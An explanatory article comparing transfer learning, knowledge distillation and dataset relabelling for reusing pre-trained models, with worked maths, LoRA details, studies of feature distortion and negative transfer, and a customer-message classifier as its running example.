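# Reusing pre-trained models: transfer learning, knowledge distillation and dataset relabelling, and how their risks compare

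## What is reused and how the risks are judged

A pre-trained model is a neural network that someone has already trained on a large dataset and whose weights or outputs other people can use. Training a capable network from scratch takes a lot of data, computing and expert labour, so engineers with a new task often reuse an existing one, which they can do in three ways. In transfer learning, they take the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and continue training them on new data. In knowledge distillation, they collect the model's outputs on inputs they choose and train a second model to reproduce those outputs. In relabelling, they use the model to label a dataset, then train another model on that dataset in the ordinary way.

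Transfer learning, knowledge distillation and dataset relabelling can each save money and time. They can also produce a model that does worse at the new task than one trained without them, or that carries over a fault nobody looked for.

### Labels, logits and loss

Suppose a company wants to sort its customer messages into ten kinds, such as billing, login trouble and delivery. A label is the correct answer for one input, here the message's kind. Staff have labelled 2,000 messages by hand, and another 200,000 archived messages are unlabelled.

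A network for this job reads a message and computes ten raw scores, one for each kind. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a customer reports a double charge and a broken login page. If the network computes a logit of 4.0 for billing, 3.3 for login trouble and 0 for each of the other eight kinds, softmax gives 61% for billing, 30% for login trouble and about 1% for each of the rest. The single answer "billing" is called a hard label, and the full list of ten probabilities is called a soft label.

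Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and that measure is the loss. The usual one for sorting tasks is cross-entropy,

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q$ is the target and $p$ the network's own probabilities. If a clerk has labelled the message "billing", $q$ is 1 for billing and 0 for everything else, and the loss comes to −log 0.61, or about 0.50. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the loss falls. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is simply $p_k - q_k$: here −0.39 for billing and +0.30 for login trouble, so a training step pushes the billing score up and the login score down.

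In *Reusing Deep Learning Models*, Davis, Jajal and colleagues (2024) define a pre-trained model as an architecture (the arrangement of the network's operations) together with its trained weights. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on new data. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, fine-tuning relies on the same basic operations as pre-training and differs only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

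### What access each kind needs

Transfer learning requires the weight files, unless the model's owner offers to run the extra training as a service. The company would download a language model, add a new output layer that produces ten scores, and train on its 2,000 labelled messages. It could adjust all the weights, adjust only some, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

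Full distillation needs output probabilities. The company would run its 200,000 unlabelled messages through a large model, the teacher, and train a small one, the student, to give the same ten probabilities for each message. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this white-box distillation, a term that also covers methods that match the signals inside the teacher's layers. Owners of the strongest models rarely allow it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most frontier models do not expose their logits, the scores from which the probabilities are calculated. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as examples of teachers from which outsiders can get only text.

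Relabelling needs only the model's text output. The company sends each unlabelled message to the model with a description of the ten kinds, stores the answer as a pseudo-label (a machine-made label used in training as if it were correct), and trains a small model on these labelled messages.

How much information the student receives depends on this access. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes between a teacher that supplies an answer, one that judges a response and one that gives probabilities. An answer gives the student one example to copy, while a judgement rates only the response the student produced. Probabilities also score the alternatives the student did not choose. For the double-charge message, they would include the 30% for login trouble.

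Each level of access to a model includes the levels below it. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone who sees the probabilities can read off the answer. A company with the weights can therefore choose among all three kinds of reuse, which a company with only text access cannot do. Someone who downloads a dataset that a model has already labelled needs no access to the model, and may not even know which model it was.

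### Where the grouping comes from

The grouping comes from software engineering, where Davis and colleagues sort the reuse of neural networks into three broad paradigms. Conceptual reuse means rebuilding a method from its published description. Deployment reuse means converting a finished model to run on other hardware or in other software. Adaptation reuse means modifying an existing model to fit a different task. The paper lists transfer learning, dataset labelling and knowledge distillation as techniques for this.

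They offer the list as examples and do not argue for it. A diagram in the same passage, which they took from earlier work, replaces labelling with quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and pruning (deleting some of the weights).

Other writers divide the field differently because their purposes differ. Pistillo and Villalobos examine how developers might evade the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a now defunct US executive order. They therefore separate fine-tuning from "model reuse", which covers distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, which use a trained agent to speed up the training of a new one. Xu and colleagues, who write about distillation, treat labelling as part of it, the first of six ways to extract knowledge from a teacher model.

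So the division into three kinds is not canonical, but it helps in judging risk because it separates methods by what the old model passes on, whether weights, probabilities or only final answers. Davis and colleagues do not claim this advantage. It matters because these outputs are very different, and a fault can reach the new model only through what that model receives.

### Where distillation turns into relabelling

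Transfer learning is easy to recognise because the new model starts from the old one's weights. Distillation and relabelling are much harder to tell apart, and with hard labels there is no distinction between them.

*One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) writes out the loss for distillation on hard labels. With $z_s$ for the student's logits and $z_t$ for the teacher's, it is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_s),\ \mathrm{argmax}(z_t)\big)$$

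where CE is the cross-entropy and argmax picks the kind with the highest score. In other words, the student treats the teacher's decision as a true label. Relabelling does exactly this. The target $q$ is 1 for the teacher's choice and 0 elsewhere, the slope is $p_k - q_k$ as before, and it makes no difference to the arithmetic whether a clerk, a stored file or a running teacher supplied $q$. Give both procedures the same messages in the same order and the same starting weights, and they yield the same student.

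Training a student on hard labels is an established form of distillation, and it predates matching the teacher's whole distribution. As *KDFP* (2026) recounts, the version that Buciluǎ and colleagues introduced in 2006 had teachers generate synthetic data on which student classifiers then trained; matching the whole distribution came with Hinton and colleagues in 2015. The older method is the usual one when the teacher is a closed language model, a setting in which *SODA* (2026) calls fine-tuning on the teacher's text the dominant approach. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes hard-label distillation in terms that would fit relabelling equally well, with the teacher's outputs forming a labelled dataset on which the student trains by the standard method. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) likewise describe their relabelling method, ReLabel,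 as "a new and efficient type of KD" (knowledge distillation).

A student trained on hard labels need not lose much accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *One Student Knows All Experts Know* reports 75.7% accuracy for distillation on soft labels and 75.4% on hard ones. That is a single comparison from 2022, and a gap of 0.3 points is too small to rely on. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) offers a reason why the gap can be small. A teacher that gives only hard labels can still train a good student if it labels a large pool of unlabelled examples, provided, roughly, that its labels preserve which class is more probable. The company's archive of 200,000 messages is such a pool.

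The practical difference is when the teacher runs. It can run during training, processing each message every time the student trains on it, or it can label the data once beforehand. If the student goes through the 200,000 messages ten times, a teacher that runs during training processes two million messages, while one that labels them beforehand processes 200,000.

This difference in timing is separate from the difference between soft and hard labels, because soft labels can also be stored before training. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a student of about 3.2 billion weights to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, once with the teacher running live and once from a store of the teacher's 100 largest probabilities at each position in the text. Using the store left the training loss nearly unchanged, cut peak memory from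 about 103 to 78 gigabytes, and cut the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. The company's store would be much smaller, at about eight megabytes for ten probabilities on each of 200,000 messages.

An older result seems to contradict this. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, compressed large image classifiers into small ones and found that stored teacher outputs worked much worse than a live teacher. On a small dataset of flower photographs, students trained on stored outputs reached a lower training loss but did worse on new pictures. This is a reason to be careful with Ryskulov and colleagues' comparison, which relies on training loss.

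I think the two findings fit together once one asks what the stored output belongs to.

 

Training on images normally crops each picture at random, so a teacher output stored for one crop does not match the new crops the student sees later. The text of a customer message stays the same throughout training, so its stored output remains exactly right. Running the teacher during training is worth the extra computation when the inputs cannot be known in advance.

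On-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores them, is the clearest such case. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) nevertheless describes two methods that train on saved teacher scores for recorded responses and need no teacher during training, although the recordings match the student's responses less well as the student changes.

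Using stored soft labels could therefore be called either knowledge distillation or dataset relabelling. The distinction is still useful because people can inspect, correct and filter a stored set of labels, and pass it on to others who never used the teacher. They can do none of this with outputs that a live teacher computes and the training program discards.

### Five measures of risk

The savings meant to justify these risks are less certain than one might expect. In 2024 Davis and colleagues knew of no direct comparison between the engineering cost of reusing a model and that of building one from scratch. They also report interviews indicating that skilled engineers sometimes took months to find a good model and fine-tune it to an acceptable level. Five measures help show what risks the company might be accepting in return for any savings: performance on the new task, loss of old abilities,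 inherited defects, errors that ordinary tests miss, and permission.

Performance on the new task needs to be compared with a baseline. If the reused model sorts 88% of messages correctly, the company still has to check whether a model trained from random weights on the same 2,000 labelled messages would have reached 80% or 90%.

Loss of old abilities matters only if the model will also be used for other tasks. If a company fine-tunes its general assistant to sort messages but still wants it to draft replies, it should test the replies before and after fine-tuning. This test is unnecessary if the model will only sort messages.

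An inherited defect is a flaw of the old model that reappears in the new one. It might be a bias, such as a tendency to misfile messages written in imperfect English, or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give the answer an attacker wants. Davis and colleagues warn that model registries often lack information about where a model came from, which makes such flaws harder to anticipate.

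Ordinary tests miss some errors because they are small. If the company holds back 500 of its labelled messages for testing, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 2.6 points either way, so the test cannot distinguish a 90% model from a 91% one. If one message in a hundred reports fraud, the test contains about five such messages, and getting all five wrong lowers a model's accuracy by only one point. The teacher could label a larger test set cheaply, but the test would then measure agreement with the teacher, so any mistake the student shares with the teacher would count as correct.

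Permission is separate from quality, because a model can pass every test even if the company had no right to build it. A licence may restrict the use of weight files, and terms of service may restrict the use of outputs. Permission is also an issue with the company's own data, because relabelling its archive with a closed model would mean sending 200,000 customer messages to someone else's servers. Xu and colleagues raise this privacy problem about closed models in general.

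## How transfer learning continues from existing weights

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. Anything the company gains or loses by transfer learning therefore comes from those weights and how far training moves them.

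### From downloaded weights to a message sorter

Of its 2,000 labelled messages, the company sets aside 500 for the final test and 200 for decisions during training (the validation set). It trains on the remaining 1,300.

Then it picks a model, and larger ones are usually better. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned nine language models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four business datasets, one of them from customer support, and larger models could reach a lower loss on all four. However, loss is a poor guide for comparing model families. Before tuning, Llama models predicted the reference answers better than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, yet wrote worse answers. The company should therefore try two or three candidates on its own messages.

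A language model's output layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so the company then replaces it with a new layer that has ten outputs. If the rest of the network produces 4,096 numbers, called features, for each message, the new layer needs 4,096 × 10 weights plus ten offsets, or 40,970 values in all, which usually start out random. Alternatively, the company could keep the old output layer and train the model to write its answer as text, such as "billing". Most of the recent experiments on language models described below use this second method.

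The company must also decide which weights may change and how fast. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is too low, training makes little progress, and if it is too high, training ruins useful weights. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) used LoRA to tune a Gemma model with one billion weights on mathematics, in batches of 16 examples per training step. The model scored 9.8% at a learning rate of 0.000011, 20.0% at 0.0002 and 1.5% at 0.002. The best rate also depended on the batch size, and was 0.0011 for batches of 128.

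One pass through the training messages is an epoch. Engineers usually stop when the loss on the validation set stops falling, which happened after about two epochs in O'Neill and colleagues' runs on 5,000 examples. By eight epochs that loss had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, but the answers did not get worse, at least according to the model that graded them. Loss can rise without quality falling because cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one, while accuracy counts them the same. The company should therefore track accuracy as well as loss. Longer training also eroded the models' general ability to follow instructions, which is another reason to stop early. The section after next covers this form of forgetting.

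### Frozen features and why early layers carry over

The most conservative variant, linear probing, leaves the old network unchanged. The company runs each message through the network once, stores the resulting 4,096 features, and trains only the 40,970 new weights. Training takes very little compute because the large network doesn't have to run again, but performance is limited by how well the old features suit the new task.

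How well copied weights suit a new task depends on the layer they come from. In image networks, the first layer nearly always learned to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the task, while the last layer had one output per class and so was specific to those classes. How well the layers in between transferred was still an open question when Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured it in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half's classes.

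The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Layer three lost a little accuracy, and layers four to seven lost more. Part of the loss came from the layers being specialised for the original task, but part had nothing to do with the new task. When the researchers froze a network's lower layers and retrained its upper layers on the same classes, accuracy still fell, most when they split the network at layer four or five. Neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other, and retraining only the upper ones could not restore that coordination.

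Copied layers also worked less well when the two tasks were less similar. With all seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy fell by 8 points for the random halves and by 25 points when one half held man-made objects and the other held natural ones. Unfreezing the copied layers removed the loss. On the random halves, the unfrozen networks beat networks trained from scratch by 1.6 points on average, even though the new task had about 645,000 training images.

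These were small convolutional networks, and the layer numbers do not apply to today's language models. But the experiment explains why engineers replace the last layer first, and why a pre-trained model can still be useful when its frozen features give poor results.

### LoRA

LoRA keeps the old weights frozen too, and the weights it adds form a small correction to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the new weight matrix as

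$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W_0$ is a pre-trained matrix, $A$ and $B$ are the matrices to train, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096. It turns 4,096 incoming numbers into 4,096 outgoing ones and has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ reduces the same incoming numbers to eight, and $B$ expands those eight back to 4,096. The network scales the result by $\alpha/r$ and adds it to the output of $W_0$. $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 weights each, so the update has 65,536, or 0.39% of the original matrix. In exchange, the correction can depend on only eight combinations of the incoming numbers. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis was that adapting a model to a new task rarely needs many more.

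$B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is also zero and training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. After training, engineers can either add the correction to $W_0$, so that the model runs at its original speed, or store the correction separately. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred tuned versions would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

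Dividing by $r$ makes the learning rate easier to set. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives the best rate for one common way of initialising the two matrices. Without the division, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. With the division, the best rate should not depend on rank.

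Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and many others copied them. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines got much better results by including the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. The number of trained weights does not explain the difference, since training 0.25 billion weights in the attention matrices worked less well than training 0.24 billion in the feed-forward layers.

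### Full fine-tuning and distorted features

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. This usually fits the new data best, but it can damage features that were already good.

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with using frozen features for image classification, testing each model on images like its training data and on images that differed from it. For example, one model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings, and another was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. On images like the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for frozen features. Across ten sets of images that differed from the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3%, compared with 66.2% for frozen features. Full fine-tuning was still more accurate on the two sets designed to imitate the training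 data.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the right output is $2(x_1 + x_2)$ and the pre-trained feature is already $x_1 + x_2$, so the network only has to learn the multiplier. In every training example, $x_2$ happens to be 0. If the feature is frozen, the output weight climbs from 0 to 2 and the network is right for every input. If all the weights are trained, the output weight and the feature's weight on $x_1$ grow together until their product is 2. With very small steps, they reach about 1.25 and 1.60 respectively. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, because its gradient is zero when $x_2$ is always 0. The training loss is now zero, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ the network outputs about 1.25 instead of 2.

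Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features along the directions that the new data covers and leaves the others unchanged, and one output layer cannot suit both. Stopping earlier does not fix this. Even when the researchers used the shifted data itself to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for frozen features.

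The remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then unfreeze the other weights. In the tiny example, the output weight would already be 2 when the feature was unfrozen, so the loss would be zero and nothing would change. In the image experiments, this order gave 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on shifted data, better than either method alone, with about the same amount of computation. On a set of animal photographs, the features moved an average distance of 0.0011, compared with 0.0188 in ordinary fine-tuning.

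It also seems to work for text. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tried it on the language model RoBERTa with 13 text classification datasets and again found smaller changes in the features and better accuracy. Part of their explanation is that the features change in proportion to the gap between the target and the predicted probability, the $p_k - q_k$ of the previous section, and a trained output layer has already made this gap small.

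They also found that training the output layer alone makes its weights large, which can make the model overconfident. On one dataset, the model's probabilities were off by 21.7 percentage points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as bad, at 21.2, so the remedy doesn't cause most of the error. Engineers can reduce the error by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature, which they choose on the validation set. This brought the two errors down to 5.5 and 5.1 points. For the double-charge message, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "billing" from 61% to 36%, but "billing" would still be the answer.

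An important exception is CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports that the two-step order did no better than other methods when CLIP was tested on shifted data. CLIP can build an output layer from the class names, and ordinary fine-tuning can start from that layer. Training the output layer first may therefore help mainly when fine-tuning would otherwise start from a random one.

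### Savings in labels, memory and time

Pre-training greatly reduces the number of labels needed, though clean comparisons with training from scratch are rare. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which pre-training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 94% to 98%, cutting errors by two-thirds with the same labels. Yosinski and colleagues trained a network from random weights on 100 labelled photographs of each ImageNet class, 100,000 in total, and it did no better than guessing. The training converged so badly, however, that better settings might have helped.

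For text, researchers more often ask how many labels a small tuned model needs to match a large general model given only instructions or a few examples. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that it needs about 100 on average across eight tasks, and considerably more for tasks with only two classes. Large models have improved a great deal since then, so the number could now be higher. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) found that a large version of RoBERTa performed below its potential with fewer than 200 examples. On these figures, the company's 1,300 examples should be enough for the common kinds of message.

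LoRA saves memory because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and with LoRA only the added weights need them. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), keeping these averages for every weight triples the memory that the weights alone would take. A model with seven billion weights at two bytes each needs 14 gigabytes to load and would need 42 with the averages, not counting anything else that training has to store. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that individuals can now tune a model of this size on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

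LoRA can also save time because it needs less computation per token. Full fine-tuning uses each $N \times N$ matrix in three multiplications per token: one to compute the output, one to pass the slope back to earlier layers, and one to work out how the matrix's own weights should change. LoRA skips the third and adds a little work for $A$ and $B$. Thinking Machines calculates that this reduces the computation per token from $3N^2$ to $2N^2 + 6Nr$, or to 67% of the original for the 4,096 matrix at rank 8.

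LoRA needs fewer operations than full fine-tuning, but it is not always faster. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 about 25% faster with LoRA. On eight H200 chips, however, O'Neill and colleagues found almost no difference in the time per step, because full fine-tuning used the hardware more efficiently. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) tuned a half-billion-weight model on eight H100s, which took 19,336 seconds with LoRA and 10,289 without it. They attribute the slowdown to the overhead of many small extra multiplications. LoRA does reliably reduce memory use, which determines what hardware the company has to rent.

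Full fine-tuning and LoRA both cost far less than pre-training. Nair and Tao estimate that pre-training a model with one billion weights costs about $100,000, while fully fine-tuning their model with half a billion weights costs $96. They also estimate that LoRA would take six hours on a consumer graphics card and cost $2.40. That is hard to believe, because their own LoRA run took more than five hours on eight much faster chips.

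### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but later work contradicted this. Thinking Machines suspected that the settings were at fault. They tuned Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA reached practically the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. To do so, it had to be applied to all layers, with a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than its added weights could store, and in some cases when batches were large.

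O'Neill and colleagues' study from September 2026 is the most thorough reply. In 72 matched comparisons with full fine-tuning, LoRA never had the lower loss, but the margins were tiny, and LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When another model graded the answers, LoRA did as well or better, so full fine-tuning's advantage in loss is not worth much to a company.

Their data was unusually clean, though, because a model had written each training answer and revised it until it passed the same grader that later scored the tuned models. The company's 2,000 labels, by contrast, come from clerks who sometimes disagree.

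*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is closer to the company's case because it tunes a text classifier, one that judges whether prompts are safe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, averaged over 15 runs each. Both rates turned out to be four times too high. This lowered the validation score by 0.2 points for full fine-tuning and by 3.4 for LoRA, which is more than the gap between the two methods. The best rate for LoRA was 0.00005, whereas O'Neill and colleagues recommend 0.001, twenty times as high, for language models that write text, so it seems unsafe to copy a default from one setting to the other.

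Full fine-tuning sometimes beats LoRA even when each method uses its own best learning rate, as it did for small image models in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026). Model size may matter as well. Nair and Tao found that full fine-tuning of a model with two billion weights scored 19.8% on school mathematics problems, against 18.5% for LoRA. On a model with 360 million weights, full fine-tuning scored below the untuned model on most of their tests, while LoRA improved on the untuned model. The drop under full fine-tuning is a case of negative transfer, the subject of the next section. However, they tried only one learning rate per method, which could explain some of the drop.

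### Choosing for the customer messages

The company should start with frozen features. They cost almost nothing and give it a score that the other variants have to beat.

LoRA is the natural next step, and its capacity is unlikely to be a problem. One label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 1,300 labels carry at most about 4,300 bits. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store two bits per weight, in which case the rank-8 update of a single matrix could hold about 131,000 bits. O'Neill and colleagues found rank 8 slightly too small and recommend 64, but their models had to learn to write whole answers. The company would do better to try five or six learning rates, with the output layer trained first.

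Full fine-tuning makes sense if the chosen model is small enough that memory does not matter and the validation set shows a real gain. With 200 messages, that set cannot detect a gain of one or two points. It also comes from the same archive as the training data, so distorted features would not show up in it. If the company plans to use the sorter on live chat, or in a country where it has just started selling, it needs a few hundred labelled messages from that setting to check for them.

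None of the variants helps much with rare kinds of message. If one message in a hundred is a fraud report, the training set contains only about 13 of them. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning reliably beat frozen features only when there were more than about 30 examples per class. Finding and labelling another fifty fraud reports would probably help more than any choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

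## When pre-training lowers performance on the new task

Suppose the company's tuned sorter gets 12% of the test messages wrong. An engineer then trains the same network from random weights on the same 1,300 messages, and this version gets 10% wrong. The downloaded weights have made the sorter worse, which researchers call negative transfer.

### Measuring the harm

People often say loosely that old knowledge "hurts" a new task, which leaves open what the comparison is with. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed measuring the harm as a gap:

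$$\text{gap} = R(A(S,T)) - R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

$S$ is the source data from the old task, $T$ is the target data from the new task, $A$ is the training method and $R$ is the expected error on the new task. A positive gap means negative transfer. For the company, the first term is 12% and the second is 10%, so the gap is +2 points. When the company has only the old weights, the source data affects training through those weights, and $\varnothing$ means starting from random weights instead.

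Measuring negative transfer requires using the same method with and without the source data. If the comparison were with the best possible method for the target data alone, a poor method that ignored the source data completely would count as a case of negative transfer. If both sides used the best possible method, the gap could never be positive, because that method can always ignore the source data.

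### Three factors behind the gap

According to Wang and colleagues, the gap depends on how much the source data differs from the target data, how many labelled target examples there are, and which method combines the two datasets. They tested this by deliberately corrupting the source data.

In one experiment the source was product photos from Amazon, and the target was photos of the same 31 kinds of object taken with a digital SLR camera. The method, DANN, trains a network to classify the photos while making its features for the two collections hard to tell apart. The researchers gave each source photo a fixed chance of distortion, such as rotation or speckling, and separately the same chance of receiving a random label. These are the resulting gaps in percentage points:

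| Target training photos with labels | Source unspoiled | 30% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | +1.2 | +18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | +6.5 | +8.9 | +28.4 |
| 50% | +4.6 | +12.1 | +18.8 | +23.2 |

The gap worsened as the researchers spoiled the source more. It also nearly always worsened as the number of target labels grew, because the network could then do well without the source. Even badly spoiled source photos helped when there were no target labels, since the alternative was guessing, but even the unspoiled Amazon photos lowered performance when half the target photos were labelled.

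Wrong labels seem to matter more than unfamiliar inputs. On an easier pair of collections, with 30% of the target photos labelled, a 90% chance of both distortion and random labels produced a gap of +8.2 points. Distorting every source photo but changing no labels produced a gap of −6.5 points. For the company, this suggests that old messages in an unfamiliar style are less dangerous than old messages sorted by different rules, such as filing double charges under "refunds".

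The choice of method mattered less, but it could still determine whether transfer helped or hurt. Across eight pairs of collections, with a 70% chance of spoiling and at most three labelled target photos per class, six deep-learning methods had average gaps ranging from −2.7 to +4.4 points. Methods like DANN, which force the two sets of features to match, tended to do better on similar collections and worse on dissimilar ones.

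In most of these experiments, the models trained with and without a second source dataset both started from ImageNet weights. The experiments therefore measure the harm from adding the second dataset, but do not show whether the ImageNet weights helped.

### Comparing with the untuned model instead

The second term of the gap is rarely worth measuring for a large language model. A network that starts with billions of random weights would learn almost no English from 1,300 customer messages, so nearly any pre-trained model would outperform it. Recent work therefore tends to compare the tuned model with the same model before tuning.

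Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from random weights shows whether pre-training helped, while comparing it with the same model before tuning shows whether the tuning helped. A language model can get worse through tuning and still be far better than one trained from scratch. Researchers use "negative transfer" both for doing worse than a model trained from scratch and for doing worse than before tuning, so readers may need to check which baseline a paper uses.

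Nair and Tao tuned small language models on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared them with the untuned models. On problems of the same kind, full fine-tuning lowered the score from 6.0% to 4.8% for a model with 135 million weights, and from 11.5% to 9.2% for the 360-million-weight model mentioned earlier. LoRA left the smaller model's score at 6.0% and raised the larger model's to 14.8%. One problem was to work out how many hair clips someone sold over two months. After full fine-tuning, the smaller model repeated "She sold half as many in May" several times and gave the wrong total.

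Nair and Tao conclude that full fine-tuning is harmful below about 500 million weights, but the evidence for a threshold is thin. If the test had 500 problems, the drop from 6.0% to 4.8% would be six problems, and they report no repeated runs. On a second test of school mathematics, the 135-million-weight model scored 1.44% both before and after tuning. They also describe a half-billion-weight model's fall from 2.33% to zero on a third test as a collapse of robustness, but the untuned model was already failing almost every problem. LoRA also lowered the score of a one-billion-weight model, from 7.0% to 6.8%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 10.4%. The single learning rate used for each method, noted earlier, may explain the drops better than model size does.

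Training from scratch is still a practical baseline for smaller networks. In object detection, which the section on relabelling covers, ImageNet pre-training can lower accuracy. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, engineers sometimes pre-train the agent on recordings and then let it practise. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which such agents ended up performing worse than agents that had only practised. In their own tests, the effect of pre-training depended on the task. In one maze, agents without pre-training never found their way and scored zero on average. In a running task with poor recordings, methods that kept the agent close to its pre-training limited its performance.

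### How copied weights amplify noise

Old weights that are useless for the new task can still do harm, even though training could change them. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for two-layer networks. In its model, each input has a signal part, which reveals the label, and a noise part, which does not. The signal is $u + v_1$ in the old task and $u + v_2$ in the new one, where $u$ is the part the tasks share. The new network inherits a fraction $\alpha$ of the old network's filters (groups of weights that respond to a pattern), and the rest of its filters start at random.

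If the noise is equally strong in both tasks, their error bound depends on

$$Q = \frac{\alpha^2 N_1^2\,\|u\|^4 + N_2^2\,\|u+v_2\|^4}{\alpha^2 N_1 + N_2}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of old and new training examples and $\|u\|$ is the strength of the shared signal. A higher $Q$ means a lower error. The old examples appear twice. In the numerator they help, but only in proportion to the shared signal. In the denominator they add noise whether or not the tasks share anything.

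With 1,000 old examples, 100 new ones and a new-task signal of strength 3, training without copying gives $\alpha = 0$ and $Q = 8{,}100$. Copying half the filters raises $Q$ to about 60,000 if the old task shares the whole signal. If it shares none, copying lowers $Q$ to about 2,300, and more old data would lower it further. Training on a lot of old data makes the copied weights large, so they strongly amplify their input. When the new task contains little of the old task's signal, they mostly amplify the new task's noise. The formula leaves out constants, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

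Copying weights reduced accuracy in simulations with no shared signal, but it helped in every comparison on real photographs that Yuan and colleagues tabulate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a network trained from scratch on 20 of the classes reached 68.35% accuracy. It reached 70.95% when it started with weights copied from a network trained on 40 other classes, and 80.35% when that network had been trained on 80 other classes. All these photographs came from the same collection and probably shared a lot of signal, so these tests were very unlikely to show harm.

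### Catastrophic overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pre-training for too long can also lower performance on the new task. They used OLMo-1B, an open language model whose developers published its weights from different points in pre-training. They tuned each of these versions to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

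Before tuning, the copies got steadily better with more pre-training. After tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion. It was also up to 3% worse at following instructions, the task it was being tuned for. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The name is rather dramatic for a loss of 2% or 3%, but the developers had paid for an extra 700 billion tokens of training that made the tuned model worse.

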